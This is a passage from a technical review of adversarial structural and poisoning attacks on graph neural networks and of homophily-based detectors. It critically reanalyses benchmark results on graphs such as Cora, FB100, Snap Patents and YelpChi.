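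Scores based on features can avoid this problem, since linked nodes may have similar features even when their labels differ. Whether they do depends on the graph. Zhu and colleagues found two graphs on which GNNGuard, which weights edges by feature similarity, did very badly. They let Nettack make as many edge changes around each target as the target had neighbours, left the features unchanged, and retrained every model on the altered graph. The table gives the share of 180 random targets that each model classified correctly.

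| Graph | h | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GNNGuard, clean | GNNGuard, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.804 | 82.8% | 18.3% | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Citeseer | 0.736 | 72.8% | 20.6% | 67.8% | 59.4% |
| FB100 | 0.531 | 56.1% | 0% | 67.2% | 0.6% |
| Snap Patents | 0.134 | 30.6% | 2.2% | 28.3% | 9.4% |

On the attacked FB100 graphs, GNNGuard got one target in 180 right. Guessing between the two genders would get about half of them right, so the attacker had almost complete control over the predictions. GNNGuard must have kept many of the edges the attacker added. Nettack changed only edges, so most targets should have kept their labels if GNNGuard had cut the added ones. The attack could be resisted, since other models in the same comparison kept an accuracy of about 60%. On Snap Patents, GNNGuard's 9.4% accuracy is also worse than guessing, which would get 20% with five classes.

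An untargeted attack would not have exposed this failure. When Mettack changed 20% of all edges, GNNGuard's accuracy over all test nodes fell by only 4.8 percentage points on FB100 and 2.7 on Snap Patents. Accuracy on Snap Patents also had little room to fall, because it started at 26.5%.

### Zero errors on Chameleon

The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues seems at first to show the opposite. It includes two heterophilous graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, in which nodes are Wikipedia pages and edges are the links between them. For each test, Ngo and colleagues chose 50 pages that the model classified correctly before the attack and reported the share that it misclassified afterwards. On Chameleon, GNNGuard misclassified 0% under all seven attacks, whether the attacker made one change or five, and whether or not the model was retrained. An undefended GCN misclassified 62% after the gradient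 attack FGA made a single change.

The rate is zero because GNNGuard had pruned every edge in the graph. A model without edges labels each page from that page's own words, so an attack on the edges cannot change its predictions. All the targets were classified correctly before the attack, and they stay correct. A classifier that gave every page the same label would get the same perfect score. Pruning every edge is equivalent to using a detector that flags every edge, with a TPR and an FPR of 100%.

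A model that ignores the links can lose accuracy on the clean graph, and the misclassification rate leaves out this loss. In the earlier comparison by Ma and colleagues, ignoring the links lowered accuracy on Chameleon by 20 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues are more careful. They include a network that uses only features, but they point out that it is immune to structural attacks and leave it out of the ranking of GNNs. It beat every GNN on the attacked Snap Patents graphs.

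Most of GNNGuard's errors on Squirrel probably weren't caused by the attacks. The misclassification rate was 35.7% for five of the attacks, 22.1% for GOttack and 18.8% for Nettack, and it barely changed between one edge change and five. The five attacks with the same rate also had the same standard deviation, though one of them, L1D-RND, is a simple baseline that picks nodes partly at random. Attacks that differ so much shouldn't have identical effects. One possible cause is that GNNGuard's predictions varied between the run that selected the targets and the run that scored them. With a standard deviation of 28 points, a few unstable runs could account for most of the errors.

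These figures are averages of the misclassification rates, so lower values mean that attacks succeeded less often. An appendix to the benchmark mislabels them as the defences' "success rates" and marks higher values as better. It then wrongly describes GRAND, another defence, as deteriorating on heterophilous graphs because its figure drops from 19.1% to 3.3%.

Ngo and colleagues also conclude that heterophilous graphs are more resistant to attack when the model is defended. As the number of changes rose from one to five, the average misclassification rate of defended models rose from 20.1% to 40.8% on homophilous graphs and from 16.1% to 23.3% on heterophilous ones. GNNGuard's zero rates help to lower the heterophilous averages, and other defences that prune edges heavily may have the same effect. Undefended models were fooled more often on heterophilous graphs than on homophilous ones after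 a single change (34.0% of targets against 27.8%), but less often after five (46.9% against 52.2%).

The ranking of the attacks is more useful to someone building a detector. Among the seven attacks on undefended models, Nettack's average rank fell from 1.6 on homophilous graphs to 5.5 on heterophilous ones, while L1D-RND's improved from 6.3 to 2.3. To add an edge, L1D-RND samples nodes at random and links the target to the one with the most neighbours, regardless of class. Its success suggests that an effective attack on a heterophilous graph need not look for nodes that disagree with the target. Nettack is also a weak test on heterophilous graphs, since with one change it fooled the GCN on only 3.1% of Chameleon's targets.

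Results on these two graphs need some caution in any case. Platonov and colleagues reported in 2023 that both contain many duplicate nodes, so copies of test pages can end up in the training data.

### When the attack raises agreement

Take a graph with two classes in which every edge joins nodes of different classes. Class-A nodes have the features (1, 0) and class-B nodes have (0, 1). A classifier that uses only the mean of a node's neighbours' features can learn to assign a node to class A when most of its neighbours belong to class B.

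A class-A node with three class-B neighbours has a neighbour mean of (0, 1), so the classifier correctly labels it A. An attacker who wants the label B has to add class-A neighbours. The third produces a tie, and the fourth changes the mean to (4/7, 3/7) and flips the label. These additions raise node-level homophily from 0 to 4/7 and the cosine between the node's features and its context from 0 to 0.8. A detector that flags cosines below 0.5 therefore raises a false alarm before the attack and no longer flags the node after the attack succeeds.

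Using predicted classes doesn't solve the problem. If the neighbours keep their own labels, none of the three shares the node's predicted class before the attack, and three of the seven do afterwards. A score that compares the neighbours with each other, such as prox2, would still change, because the neighbours all belong to one class before the attack and to two afterwards.

This classifier uses only a node's immediate neighbours and ignores the node's own features. A two-layer GCN also uses the node's own features and its neighbours' neighbours, which makes attacks of this kind harder. Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows when these attacks remain possible. It keeps the idealised setting of Theorem 1 but covers graphs below the chance level of homophily. As before, the target has d neighbours, and the gambit, the node at the other end of the changed edge, has dₐ neighbours and a correct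 predicted label. There are C classes.

- If d is at most C − 2, only changes that increase heterophily raise the attack loss.
- If d is larger but dₐ is below (d + 2)(C − 1)/(d − C + 2), the same holds.
- If dₐ is at or above that value, only changes that *reduce* heterophily raise the loss, provided that h is below

[dₐ(d − C + 2) − (d + 2)(C − 1)] / [(d + 1) · C · dₐ]

These conditions follow from the expression derived earlier for Theorem 1, where the effect of linking the target to a gambit of another class was proportional to 1/(d+1) + g(dₐ). The first term comes from the gambit's own features and the second from the average over the gambit and its neighbours. On a heterophilous graph, other classes dominate this average when the gambit has many neighbours, so g(dₐ) is negative. When it falls below −1/(d+1), the expression becomes negative. Linking a class-A target to another class-A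 node then harms the target, because the node's neighbours contribute more to the target than the node's own features do. Solving g(dₐ) < −1/(d+1) for h gives the bound above.

With five classes and a target that has ten neighbours, the gambit needs at least seven neighbours (the exact bound is 48/7, or about 6.9). With seven, it works only if h is below 0.003. This limit on h rises to 0.084 with 20 neighbours and 0.119 with 100, but it never exceeds 7/55, or about 0.127, however many neighbours the gambit has.

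The Snap Patents sample also has five classes, and its h of 0.134 is just above that limit. The reversal could occur there only if the target had at least 12 neighbours. With exactly 12, the gambit would need more than 190, and with 20 it would still need more than 30, while the average patent in the graph has only about five links.

Graphs with two classes reverse much more easily. If the target and the gambit each have ten neighbours, the bound is 0.4, and chance level is 0.5. Fraud detection usually has two classes, but the theorem also assumes that both classes have the same homophily, and fraudsters and honest users rarely do.

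### What Nettack did on FB100 and Snap Patents

On both graphs, Zhu and colleagues again allowed Nettack one change per target. They counted 112 effective attacks on FB100 and 51 on Snap Patents, all of which added an edge. Every added edge joined nodes of different predicted classes, but only half of those on FB100, as already noted, and 64.7% of those on Snap Patents joined nodes of different true classes. The remaining edges linked the target to a node of its own true class and so raised its agreement with its neighbours.

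The same-class links are explained by the GCN's errors, not by the reversal in Theorem 2. Nearly all the gambits had only one or two neighbours, and none had more than five. Whenever the GCN had classified the gambit correctly, the attack linked nodes of different classes. The same-class links all went to gambits that the GCN had wrongly assigned to another class. Such nodes are common when the GCN classifies only 56% of targets correctly on FB100 and 31% on Snap Patents.

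A detector's success depends on how the attacker's edges compare with genuine ones. On FB100, 50% of the added edges and 47% of real friendships join people of different genders, so the true labels give almost no information about which edges are fake. On Snap Patents, 35% of the added edges join patents of the same class, compared with 13% of real edges, so a detector that flags links between different classes would do worse than guessing, even with perfect labels.

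The perfect score for predicted classes is less useful than it looks. It uses predictions from a GCN on the clean graph, which a defender may not have. The defender also needs to know how many clean edges join nodes with different predicted classes. If a classifier is right only 31% of the time, most clean edges could easily join such nodes.

### Attackers who fit in better than honest users

An attacker can also have features more similar to their neighbours' than an honest user typically does. This could happen with fake reviews, because a group promoting a product may post many similar reviews of it within a short time.

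Bayram and Cordy found this pattern in YelpChi. They used 45,954 reviews, 14.5% of them fraudulent, and linked reviews of the same product posted in the same month. The average cosine between a review's features and its sign-corrected context was 0.293 for honest reviews and 0.306 for fraudulent ones, a gap of −0.013. A detector that flags low values would therefore rate fraudulent reviews as slightly less suspicious, on average, than honest ones. If the cosines in both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the detector's AUROC would be 0.46, and flagging high values instead would raise it only to 0.54.

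The learned detector CB-RBM was also much weaker on YelpChi than on the wallet and Reddit graphs. The table adds Tolokers, a graph of 11,758 crowdsourcing workers, 21.8% of them unreliable. The last column gives the range over the four simulated attacks described earlier.

| Graph | Average cosine, honest nodes | Average cosine, real attackers | CB-RBM's AUROC on simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
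| Ethereum wallets | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.976–0.999 |
| Reddit | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.973–1.000 |
| YelpChi | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.749–0.982 |
| Tolokers | 0.215 | below 0.215 | 0.964–0.989 |

On YelpChi, CB-RBM had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.79 on three of the four attacks. At the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught 34.5% of Isolated Injection attacks, 41.5% of Feature Camouflage and 15.0% of Sybil. On the fourth attack, Relation Camouflage, it had an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 86.5%. GraphSAGE, trained on labelled fraud, had an AUROC of at least 0.896 on all four.

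Bayram and Cordy attribute the weak results to the negative gap, but that explanation doesn't fit the attacks they simulated. Isolated Injection and Feature Camouflage both give the attacker a context of random noise, so how well real fraudsters match their neighbourhoods is irrelevant. Reddit has a larger negative gap (−0.03), yet CB-RBM detected all four simulated attacks there. Low agreement among honest nodes can't be the whole explanation either, because it is even lower on Tolokers. The model may have failed to learn what a normal context looks like on YelpChi, perhaps because two reviews of the same product in the same month often have little else in common.

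The gap should matter when attackers keep their own neighbourhoods. This would explain why CB-RBM did better on real phishing wallets than on real banned Reddit users in the earlier test. The phishing wallets match their contexts less well than honest wallets do. The banned users match theirs slightly better than honest users, and the detector caught only 11% of them at its usual threshold. Both results are in the expected direction, though two graphs are not much evidence. Before deploying such a detector, a defender with even a few dozen confirmed attackers should compare their average agreement with that of honest nodes. If the attackers' average is the same or higher, good results on simulated injections are weak evidence that the detector will catch real attackers.

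Bayram and Cordy suggest that CB-RBM can still be useful on YelpChi as a second stage that cancels another detector's alarm when CB-RBM classifies the node as normal. After simulated drift, it cancelled between 87.6% and 93.5% of the false alarms from seven other detectors. But CB-RBM classifies about 93% of *all* honest reviews as normal after the same drift, so cancelling 93% of alarms at random would do about as well on this measure. CB-RBM would also cancel correct alarms, because on average it catches 44% of the simulated attackers on YelpChi. If its misses are unrelated to the first detector's, the combination would lose more than half of the attackers the first detector found.

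### Fraudsters among honest neighbours

Fraudsters often link mainly to honest users, to reach victims or to hide. *NAAST-GNN* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plots the share of each node's neighbours that are honest in four fraud graphs: YelpChi, Amazon reviewers, a payment network called T-Finance and a social network called T-Social. The fraudulent share of nodes ranges from 3.0% in T-Social to 14.5% in YelpChi.

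They found two problems, whose importance varied by graph. On YelpChi, the main problem was that honest and fraudulent nodes have overlapping neighbourhoods. On T-Finance, it was that neighbourhoods differ greatly within a single class.

Unequal class sizes alone can make fraudulent nodes look far less homophilous than honest ones. If YelpChi's links ignored class, node-level homophily would average 0.855 for honest reviews and 0.145 for fraudulent ones. A detector could not use this gap, because computing it requires each review's true label, and both kinds of review would have the same mix of classes among their neighbours.

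Using predicted labels makes the problem worse. If a GCN gives a fraudulent review the label of its mostly honest neighbours, as happened to paper 7 in the eight-paper graph, the review gets a high agreement score. A check on predicted classes is therefore most likely to clear the fraudulent reviews that the classifier missed.

Feature-based scores don't have this circularity, but they have to distinguish a fraudster from honest neighbours without relying on the class. In YelpChi, the sign-corrected cosines of honest and fraudulent reviews differ by only about 0.01 on average, which leaves very little signal for such a score.

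### One graph with several normal levels

The variation Guo and colleagues found within T-Finance's classes can make a detector fail even when the graph as a whole is homophilous. T-Finance links accounts that have transacted, and human experts labelled accounts involved in fraud, money laundering or online gambling. Honest accounts in such a network can have very different kinds of neighbours, so one threshold has to cover several normal levels of agreement.

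Suppose a graph has 10,000 clean nodes, of which 7,000 have agreement scores averaging 0.8 and 3,000 have scores averaging 0.3. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The overall average is 0.65, so the graph looks fairly homophilous. A threshold that flags 5% of all clean nodes is about 0.20.

Nearly all of the 500 false alarms are in the smaller group, where one clean node in six is flagged. If an attack lowers the scores of some nodes in the larger group from an average of 0.8 to 0.4, with the same spread, the detector flags only 2% of them, because their new scores are still higher than those of most clean nodes in the smaller group. A threshold set for the larger group alone, also at 5% false alarms, would be 0.64 and would catch 99% of them.

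The overall false positive rate is 5%, as intended, so it shows neither problem. The true positive rate could also look good if the attacks in the test happen to target the smaller group. A defender can reveal the problems by reporting both rates separately for different kinds of node, such as shops and customers, or new and old accounts.

Grouping nodes by their number of neighbours is useful on any graph, because a node with one neighbour can only have a node-level homophily of 0 or 1. If each of Cora's citations had an 80% chance of joining papers on the same topic, one in five papers with a single neighbour would have a homophily of 0 without any attack. For a paper with ten neighbours, the chance of a homophily of 0.3 or less would be under 0.1%.

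Nodes with few neighbours have the least reliable scores and are also the easiest to attack. Ngo and colleagues found that, across four undefended models and three of the strongest attacks, attackers got 88% of targeted Cora papers with one neighbour misclassified, compared with 61% of those with five and 6% of those with 14. A detector that ignores nodes with few neighbours to avoid false alarms would therefore leave out the most vulnerable nodes.

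## Adapting the check to heterophilous graphs

A detector can work even when linked nodes differ, as long as unattacked neighbourhoods are predictable. If shops trade only with customers, a shop linked only to other shops is suspicious, even though it resembles its neighbours.

### Surprise under a compatibility matrix

Each row of a class compatibility matrix gives the share of one class's links that go to each class, including its own. The homophily ratio h is a weighted average of the diagonal entries, so it leaves out how links between different classes are distributed.

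A neighbour's surprise is −ln of the share for its class in the node's row of the matrix. A neighbourhood's surprise is the average over its members, and high values are suspicious.

In the earlier attack, the attacker added four class-A neighbours to a class-A node that had three class-B neighbours. The table gives the surprise under three matrices, in which 90%, 10% and 50% of each class's links stay within the class.

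| Neighbours of the class-A node | Homophilous (90%) | Heterophilous (10%) | Links ignore class (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: three B | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| After: three B and four A | 1.05 | 1.36 | 0.69 |

With the homophilous matrix, the honest node looks suspicious and the attack makes it look less suspicious, which is the mistake described in the previous section. With the heterophilous matrix, the attack raises the surprise from 0.11 to 1.36. A detector that uses the target's new, wrong label gets 1.05, which is still far above 0.11. In the last column every neighbour is equally surprising, so no attack can change the score.

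The surprise score needs a correction when classes are unequal in size. If 3% of edge ends are at fraudsters and links form independently of class, a fraudulent neighbour has a surprise of −ln 0.03 ≈ 3.5 for every node, because fraudsters are rare. Subtracting −ln of the neighbour's class share of edge ends removes this effect, leaving zero in this example.

This score is an illustration, not a tested detector. The tested methods described below apply similar ideas to features or to the classifier itself.

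### When heterophily is informative

Ma and colleagues work out when a GCN can classify well on a heterophilous graph. In their model, a node's class determines the distribution of its features, and each neighbour's class is an independent draw from the node's row of the compatibility matrix. They prove that one round of averaging gives all nodes of a class the same expected result. Their upper limit on the chance of a large deviation from that result shrinks exponentially as the number of neighbours grows. The GCN can therefore do well if different classes have clearly different rows, especially when nodes have many neighbours.

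A detector benefits from the same conditions, because a fixed row makes an honest neighbourhood predictable and differences between rows make the wrong kind of neighbourhood easier to detect. Ma and colleagues also study a two-class graph in which nodes link with probability p within a class and q between classes. The two rows are (p, q)/(p + q) and (q, p)/(p + q). They differ by the same amount whether p is nine times q or q is nine times p. When p = q, the rows are identical and links carry no information about class.

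Label informativeness, the measure from Platonov and colleagues, puts a number on this:

label informativeness = Σ p(a, b) · ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ] / ( −Σ p(a) · ln p(a) )

Here p(a, b) is the chance that a random edge, followed in a random direction, leads from class a to class b, and p(a) is the share of edge ends in class a. The numerator is the average reduction in surprise from knowing the node's row instead of only the overall class shares. The 90% and 10% matrices above both have an informativeness of 0.53, and the 50% matrix has zero.

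The homophily ratio h cannot replace this calculation, because graphs with the same h can differ widely in informativeness. The Snap Patents sample has five classes and an h of 0.134. Assuming equal numbers of edge ends per class, informativeness would be only 0.01 if each class spread its links to other classes evenly over all four, but 0.38 if each class split them between two particular classes. FB100 has a higher h, 0.531, but two genders with equally many edge ends would give an informativeness of only about 0.003.

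Estimating the whole matrix takes more labelled links than estimating h, because five classes have 15 kinds of link. A defender can use predicted classes instead, but a classifier that tends to give neighbours the same label makes the graph look more homophilous than it is.

### Flipping the signs of opposed features

Bayram and Cordy's sign correction needs no labels. For each feature, they compute the correlation across training nodes between a node's value and its neighbours' average. If the correlation is negative, they multiply the neighbours' average by −1 before comparing it with the node. This takes one pass over the graph.

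In the earlier two-class graph where every honest edge joins different classes, subtracting each feature's average of 0.5 turns class A's (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and class B's (0, 1) into (−0.5, 0.5). Linked nodes have opposite values, so the correction flips the sign of both features in the context. For the class-A node in the attack above, the cosine with its corrected context is 1 before the attack and −1 after it. Without the sign flips, it would rise from −1 to 1. Subtracting the averages also matters, because with the original features the corrected cosine would be 0 before the attack, and an honest node would look no better than one with an unrelated context.

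The correction is less effective when there are more classes. Suppose class A links only to class B, and class C only to class D. With the same preparation, a class-A node has a corrected cosine of 1/3 with a neighbour from any of the other three classes. The score therefore shows that the neighbour belongs to another class, but not whether that class is B. A learned detector such as CB-RBM combines several features and could detect that difference.

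Bayram and Cordy tested the effect of wrong signs in CB-RBM by flipping a random share of them, while keeping the trained model and its threshold fixed.

| Share of signs flipped | FPR, wallets | FPR, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 19.1% | 11.6% |
| 25% | 94.4% | 93.4% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97.5% |

The detector still caught at least 97.5% of Isolated Injection attacks in every case, but this means little when it flags nearly every node. On the wallet graph, 25% of the features is only about ten. Re-estimating the signs from current unlabelled nodes recovered every sign and brought the FPR back to 5.0% on both graphs.

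The test mainly shows the danger of changing the signs after training. CB-RBM uses the context only through learned weighted sums, so a model trained with some wrong signs could compensate by reversing the corresponding weights. Signs can also change after training if a defender refits them on too few nodes. On Reddit, samples of 53 or 106 nodes sometimes produced wrong signs, but samples of 1,061 never did. Fraudsters in the training pool did not change any signs, even when they made up 10% of it.

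### Comparing the neighbours' features

In *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, Zhu and Ai (2024) argue that attackers tend to link nodes whose *neighbours* have different features, on both homophilous and heterophilous graphs. Zhu and Ai score an edge by adding up the features of each endpoint's neighbours and taking the cosine between the two sums. A second version uses nodes two steps away.

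Zhu and Ai attacked Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages, with Mettack and Min-Max. The cosine similarity between the features of a link's two endpoints had a similar distribution for malicious and ordinary links. When they used the features of neighbours one or two steps away instead, the average similarity was much lower for malicious links. At five and ten steps the distributions overlapped again, because repeated averaging makes all nodes look alike. These results are shown in density plots, which don't give detection or false alarm rates.

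The score can fail badly on other heterophilous graphs. In the two-class graph, a class-A node's neighbours all belong to B and vice versa, so every honest edge has a cosine of zero. If each class-A node the attacker links to the target has three class-B neighbours of its own, the attacker's edges have a cosine of 0.82. A detector that flags low values would flag the honest edges and miss the attack.

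Zhu and Ai support their claim with a theorem they describe as independent of homophily. But its formula multiplies each similarity by the product of the two nodes' prediction errors, and that product can be negative. The formula also describes how the loss changes during a training step, not how it changes when someone adds an edge. The score seems to work only if linked nodes have similar neighbourhoods, which is plausible for Wikipedia pages because pages that link to each other probably share many links.

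NSPGNN, the model that Zhu and Ai built on this score, builds a new graph instead of flagging edges. It links each node to those with the most similar neighbourhoods and uses the least similar nodes as a contrast. On Squirrel, its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 41.5% when Min-Max changed 25% of the links. The best of the seven models in that comparison that did not use the score reached 33.2%. On Crocodile, another Wikipedia graph, the rival model GARNET did slightly better at the same attack strength, with 60.8% against NSPGNN's 59.4%.

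Building the new graph by comparing every pair of nodes would take about 12 billion cosines on the wallet graph, although approximate search methods could reduce this. A detector that only scores existing edges needs one cosine per edge.

### Counting only even steps

In a two-class graph, a node two steps away has the same class as the starting node if both links join nodes of the same class or both join nodes of different classes. If a share h of every node's neighbours belongs to its own class and the two links are independent, the probability of this is h² + (1 − h)², which is 0.82 when h is either 0.9 or 0.1.

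Lei, Wang and colleagues built the classifier *EvenNet* on this symmetry. It transforms each node's features separately, then computes a learned weighted sum of the results from the node itself and from nodes an even number of steps away. A model that also uses odd steps learns from the training graph whether a direct neighbour's class is evidence for or against a node being in that class, and it misclassifies nodes if the test graph has the opposite tendency.

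Lei and colleagues tested this on synthetic two-class graphs. After training on a homophilous graph, GPR-GNN, which uses all steps, was 95.9% accurate on another homophilous graph but 53.5% accurate on a heterophilous one. EvenNet was 95.3% and 94.6% accurate, respectively.

EvenNet also had the highest accuracy when Mettack and Min-Max attacks changed 20% of the edges in three homophilous graphs. It beat a GCN by 5 to 21 percentage points across the six combinations of attack and graph. But GPR-GNN, which keeps the odd steps, was only 0.7 to 1.6 points behind EvenNet, so leaving them out explains little of the advantage over a GCN.

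The gain may be small partly because attacks also disturb two-step homophily. After the Mettack attack on Cora, one-step homophily was 0.42 in the training part of the graph and 0.70 in the test part, a gap of 0.28. The two-step gap was 0.13. Under Min-Max, the two-step gap was 0.32, only a little smaller than the one-step gap of 0.38.

EvenNet's computation grows only linearly with the number of edges. On clean graphs it was usually one or two points less accurate than GPR-GNN.

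EvenNet does not flag attacks, but a defender could use the same idea to score each node by comparing it with the nodes two steps away. In the example, all the nodes two steps from the target belong to class A before the attack. Those reached through the four added neighbours belong to class B, so the share of class A falls from 1 to 3/7 if each neighbour counts equally. In the original homophilous example, where the attacker added five class-B neighbours, the share falls from 1 to 3/8, so the same rule detects both attacks.

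An attacker can avoid this score by injecting nodes that link only to the target, because they add no new nodes two steps away. The score is also weaker with many classes. With five classes, no same-class links, and links spread evenly over the other classes, a node two steps away has the same class only 25% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

### Keeping a node's own features separate

A GCN averages a node's own features with its neighbours' features, so each added neighbour reduces the weight of the node's own. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping the two separate. The simplest version gives the node's own features a fixed weight α and the mean of its neighbours' features a weight of 1 − α.

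In the example with three class-A neighbours, the attacker needed five class-B neighbours to flip the label. With α = 0.3 the attacker needs eight, and with α = 0.5 no number is enough, because class A always has more than half the total weight.

Theorem 3 by Zhu and colleagues generalises this in the idealised setting of their first theorem. If h is above the chance level and α is greater than 1/(1 + dₐ), any harmful change raises the attack loss by less than it would in an ordinary layer. Here dₐ is the number of neighbours of the node at the other end of the changed edge. The theorem doesn't cover graphs below the chance level, so the support there comes from experiments.

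The table shows the share of Nettack's targets that each model classified correctly after training on the attacked graph. GPR-GNN, GraphSAGE and APPNP keep a node's own features separate from its neighbours' features. "Low-rank" models first replace the graph with an approximation that keeps its broad patterns and drops much of the fine detail.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 | Snap Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
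| GCN | 18.3% | 20.6% | 0% | 2.2% |
| GPR-GNN | 21.7% | 24.4% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 36.7% | 31.7% | 33.9% | 16.7% |
| APPNP | 58.3% | 56.1% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| GCN, low-rank | 53.3% | 28.9% | 41.7% | 25.0% |
| GraphSAGE, low-rank | 71.7% | 67.8% | 60.0% | 26.7% |
| Features only | 64.4% | 70.6% | 57.8% | 30.0% |

Separation helped every time, but sometimes very little. GPR-GNN got almost every FB100 target wrong, and GraphSAGE still did worse on that dataset than guessing between the two genders. CPGNN, a separated model that learns a compatibility matrix during training, got 49.4% on FB100 and 21.7% on Snap Patents, both about chance.

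The low-rank GraphSAGE looks much better, but it doesn't consistently beat the features-only classifier in the last row. It is clearly ahead on Cora, about two points ahead on FB100, and behind on the other two graphs. Giving more weight to a node's own features makes a model harder to attack partly because it makes the model more like a classifier that ignores the links.

GPR-GNN's results also give reason for caution about EvenNet. The two models performed almost equally well against untargeted attacks, the kind Lei and colleagues designed EvenNet to resist, but those results don't show how well EvenNet would resist a targeted attack such as Nettack.

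### Checking against a features-only classifier

A features-only classifier can also serve as a cross-check, because structural attacks cannot affect it. If it and the GNN label a node differently, the links may have changed the GNN's prediction. This check doesn't assume that neighbours are alike. DETECTA's optional first step similarly compares a node's prediction with and without its edges.

The main problem is false alarms, because a node's links often change its predicted label for good reasons. On the clean Cora graph, a GCN classified 82.8% of Zhu and colleagues' targets correctly, and the features-only classifier 64.4%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 18.4% of these nodes without any attack. On Snap Patents, each was right about 30% of the time. If their errors were unrelated and evenly spread over the classes, they would disagree on nearly 80% of clean patents. A defender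 would have to flag only disagreements in which both classifiers are confident, and would therefore miss some attacks.

Label poisoning, in which the attacker changes training labels but not features or links, is a different test of features-only scoring. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, propose CoLAT, a defence that scores each labelled node by how badly its label fits those of its neighbours, then changes the labels of the highest-scoring nodes during training. Some of these changes restore the correct label, and the others make the classifier less sensitive to wrong ones.

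CoLAT raised a GCN's accuracy from 35.6% to 67.4% on Cora ML, a larger version of Cora, when the SMulti attack corrupted 30% of the training labels. On Actor, a graph of film actors with five classes and an h of 0.22, it raised accuracy only from 10.8% to 14.4%, which is worse than guessing. CoLAT learns largely from pairs of linked nodes with the same label, and Actor has few such pairs.

Bissessur and colleagues then tried scoring Actor's nodes by classification loss instead, using either a GCN or a features-only network. Accuracy was higher with the features-only network in eight of nine settings, by at most two percentage points, and one point lower in the ninth. Results varied between runs by about that much or more, so this is weak evidence for features-only scoring. The features-only network is also less protected here than under a structural attack, because it trains on the same corrupted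 labels.

### Uninformative links and regional differences

NSPGNN, EvenNet, separate aggregation and CoLAT make classification sturdier but raise no alarms, so an investigator needs one of the scores.

Graphs whose regions follow different linking patterns are also difficult to check. Suppose 90% of links stay within a class in one half of a two-class graph and 10% do in the other half. Each half has a label informativeness of 0.53, but the combined matrix has 0.5 in every entry and an informativeness of zero. The feature correlations cancel out in the same way, so each estimated sign is down to chance, and either sign is wrong for half the graph. Two-step agreement is 0.82 in both halves, so it remains usable as long as paths rarely cross between them.

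| Method | Raises alarms? | If links ignore class | If links differ by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise under a compatibility matrix | Yes | Fails | Needs a matrix for each region |
| Sign-corrected feature score | Yes | Works only if linked nodes' features are still related | Needs signs for each region |
| Similarity of neighbours' features | The edge score can, NSPGNN does not | Works only if linked nodes still have similar neighbourhoods | One threshold may not suit every region |
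| Even steps | A two-step score can, EvenNet does not | Fails | Works with two classes if paths stay within a region |
| Separate own features | No | Has to rely on the node's own features | One set of weights may not suit every region |
| Comparison with a features-only classifier | Yes | Works if features predict the class | Works if features predict the class in the same way everywhere |

Fitting a separate matrix or set of signs for each region works only if the defender can identify the regions in advance and has enough nodes in each. The sign test on Reddit suggests that a hundred nodes may be too few.

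If links carry no information about class, it may be better to classify nodes by their features alone. On the clean FB100 and Snap Patents graphs, a defender who replaced the GCN with the features-only classifier would lose at most two percentage points of accuracy.

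## Attacks that leave agreement intact

A detector that raises no alarms may still have missed an attack, even on a strongly homophilous graph. An effective attack usually lowers agreement on such a graph, but scores vary so much among unattacked nodes that an attacked node's score can fall and still look ordinary. Fraudulent reviews on YelpChi blend in without being designed to, while UGBA deliberately makes its trigger nodes resemble their targets.

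### Injected nodes that match their neighbours

Chen and colleagues measured how much an injection attack gains by preserving homophily. Their attacker adds nodes after training and knows neither the classifier's architecture nor its parameters. Attacks that ignored homophily produced a visible group of nodes with unusually low agreement scores, and GNNGuard and similar filters prevented most of the damage. Chen and colleagues then repeated the attacks while also rewarding similarity between the injected nodes and their neighbours.

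The table shows the best accuracy that any similarity filter reached against each of five untargeted attacks, given as a range. Computers is a graph of products that people buy together, and Arxiv is a large citation graph.

| Graph | No attack | Attacks that ignore homophily | Attacks that preserve homophily | Features-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.1–83.6% | 42.2–57.0% | 61.8% |
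| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.7–74.8% | 60.9–70.2% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 93.2% | 84.9–88.3% | 74.8–80.9% | 84.1% |
| Arxiv | 70.8% | 64.5–68.5% | 45.6–59.3% | 52.5% |

On Cora, the ordinary attacks reduced the best filter's accuracy by less than three percentage points, while the homophily-preserving attacks reduced it by between 29 and 44. On both Cora and Computers, the homophily-preserving attacks left the filtered GNN less accurate than a classifier that ignores the links. Their effect was smallest on Citeseer, at 5 to 14 points.

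These figures are accuracies, not detection rates. But the filters cut edges between dissimilar nodes, so the large drops in accuracy suggest that many of the attackers' edges joined nodes similar enough to pass the filters. A detector that flags nodes by the same similarity would probably miss these edges too.

Defences that don't depend on similarity alone held up better. The strongest models in the comparison added layer normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, and adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs. The best kept 75.3% to 79.5% accuracy on Cora under the homophily-preserving attacks, down from 87.3% without an attack.

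Nodes that match their neighbours can still stand out in other ways. *JANUS* (2025) reports that a detector found the nodes injected by one homophily-preserving attack with an AUROC of 0.90, but scored only 0.48 against the paper's own, newer attack.

### Fake users in a private graph

*Devil's Hand* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies poisoning in locally private graph learning. In these systems, users add random noise to their features before sending them to a server. The server averages over neighbours to reduce the noise, then trains a GNN. The attacker registers fake users and links them to real ones.

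By default, the attack targeted 9% of users and added eight fake users for every ten targets. A GCN's accuracy on the targets fell from 84.2% to 66.1% on Cora, from 89.1% to 81.2% on a Facebook graph and from 61.2% to 58.4% on a graph of Twitch users. The distribution of homophily over each graph barely changed. Checks based on communities and on clusters of features also showed nothing unusual.

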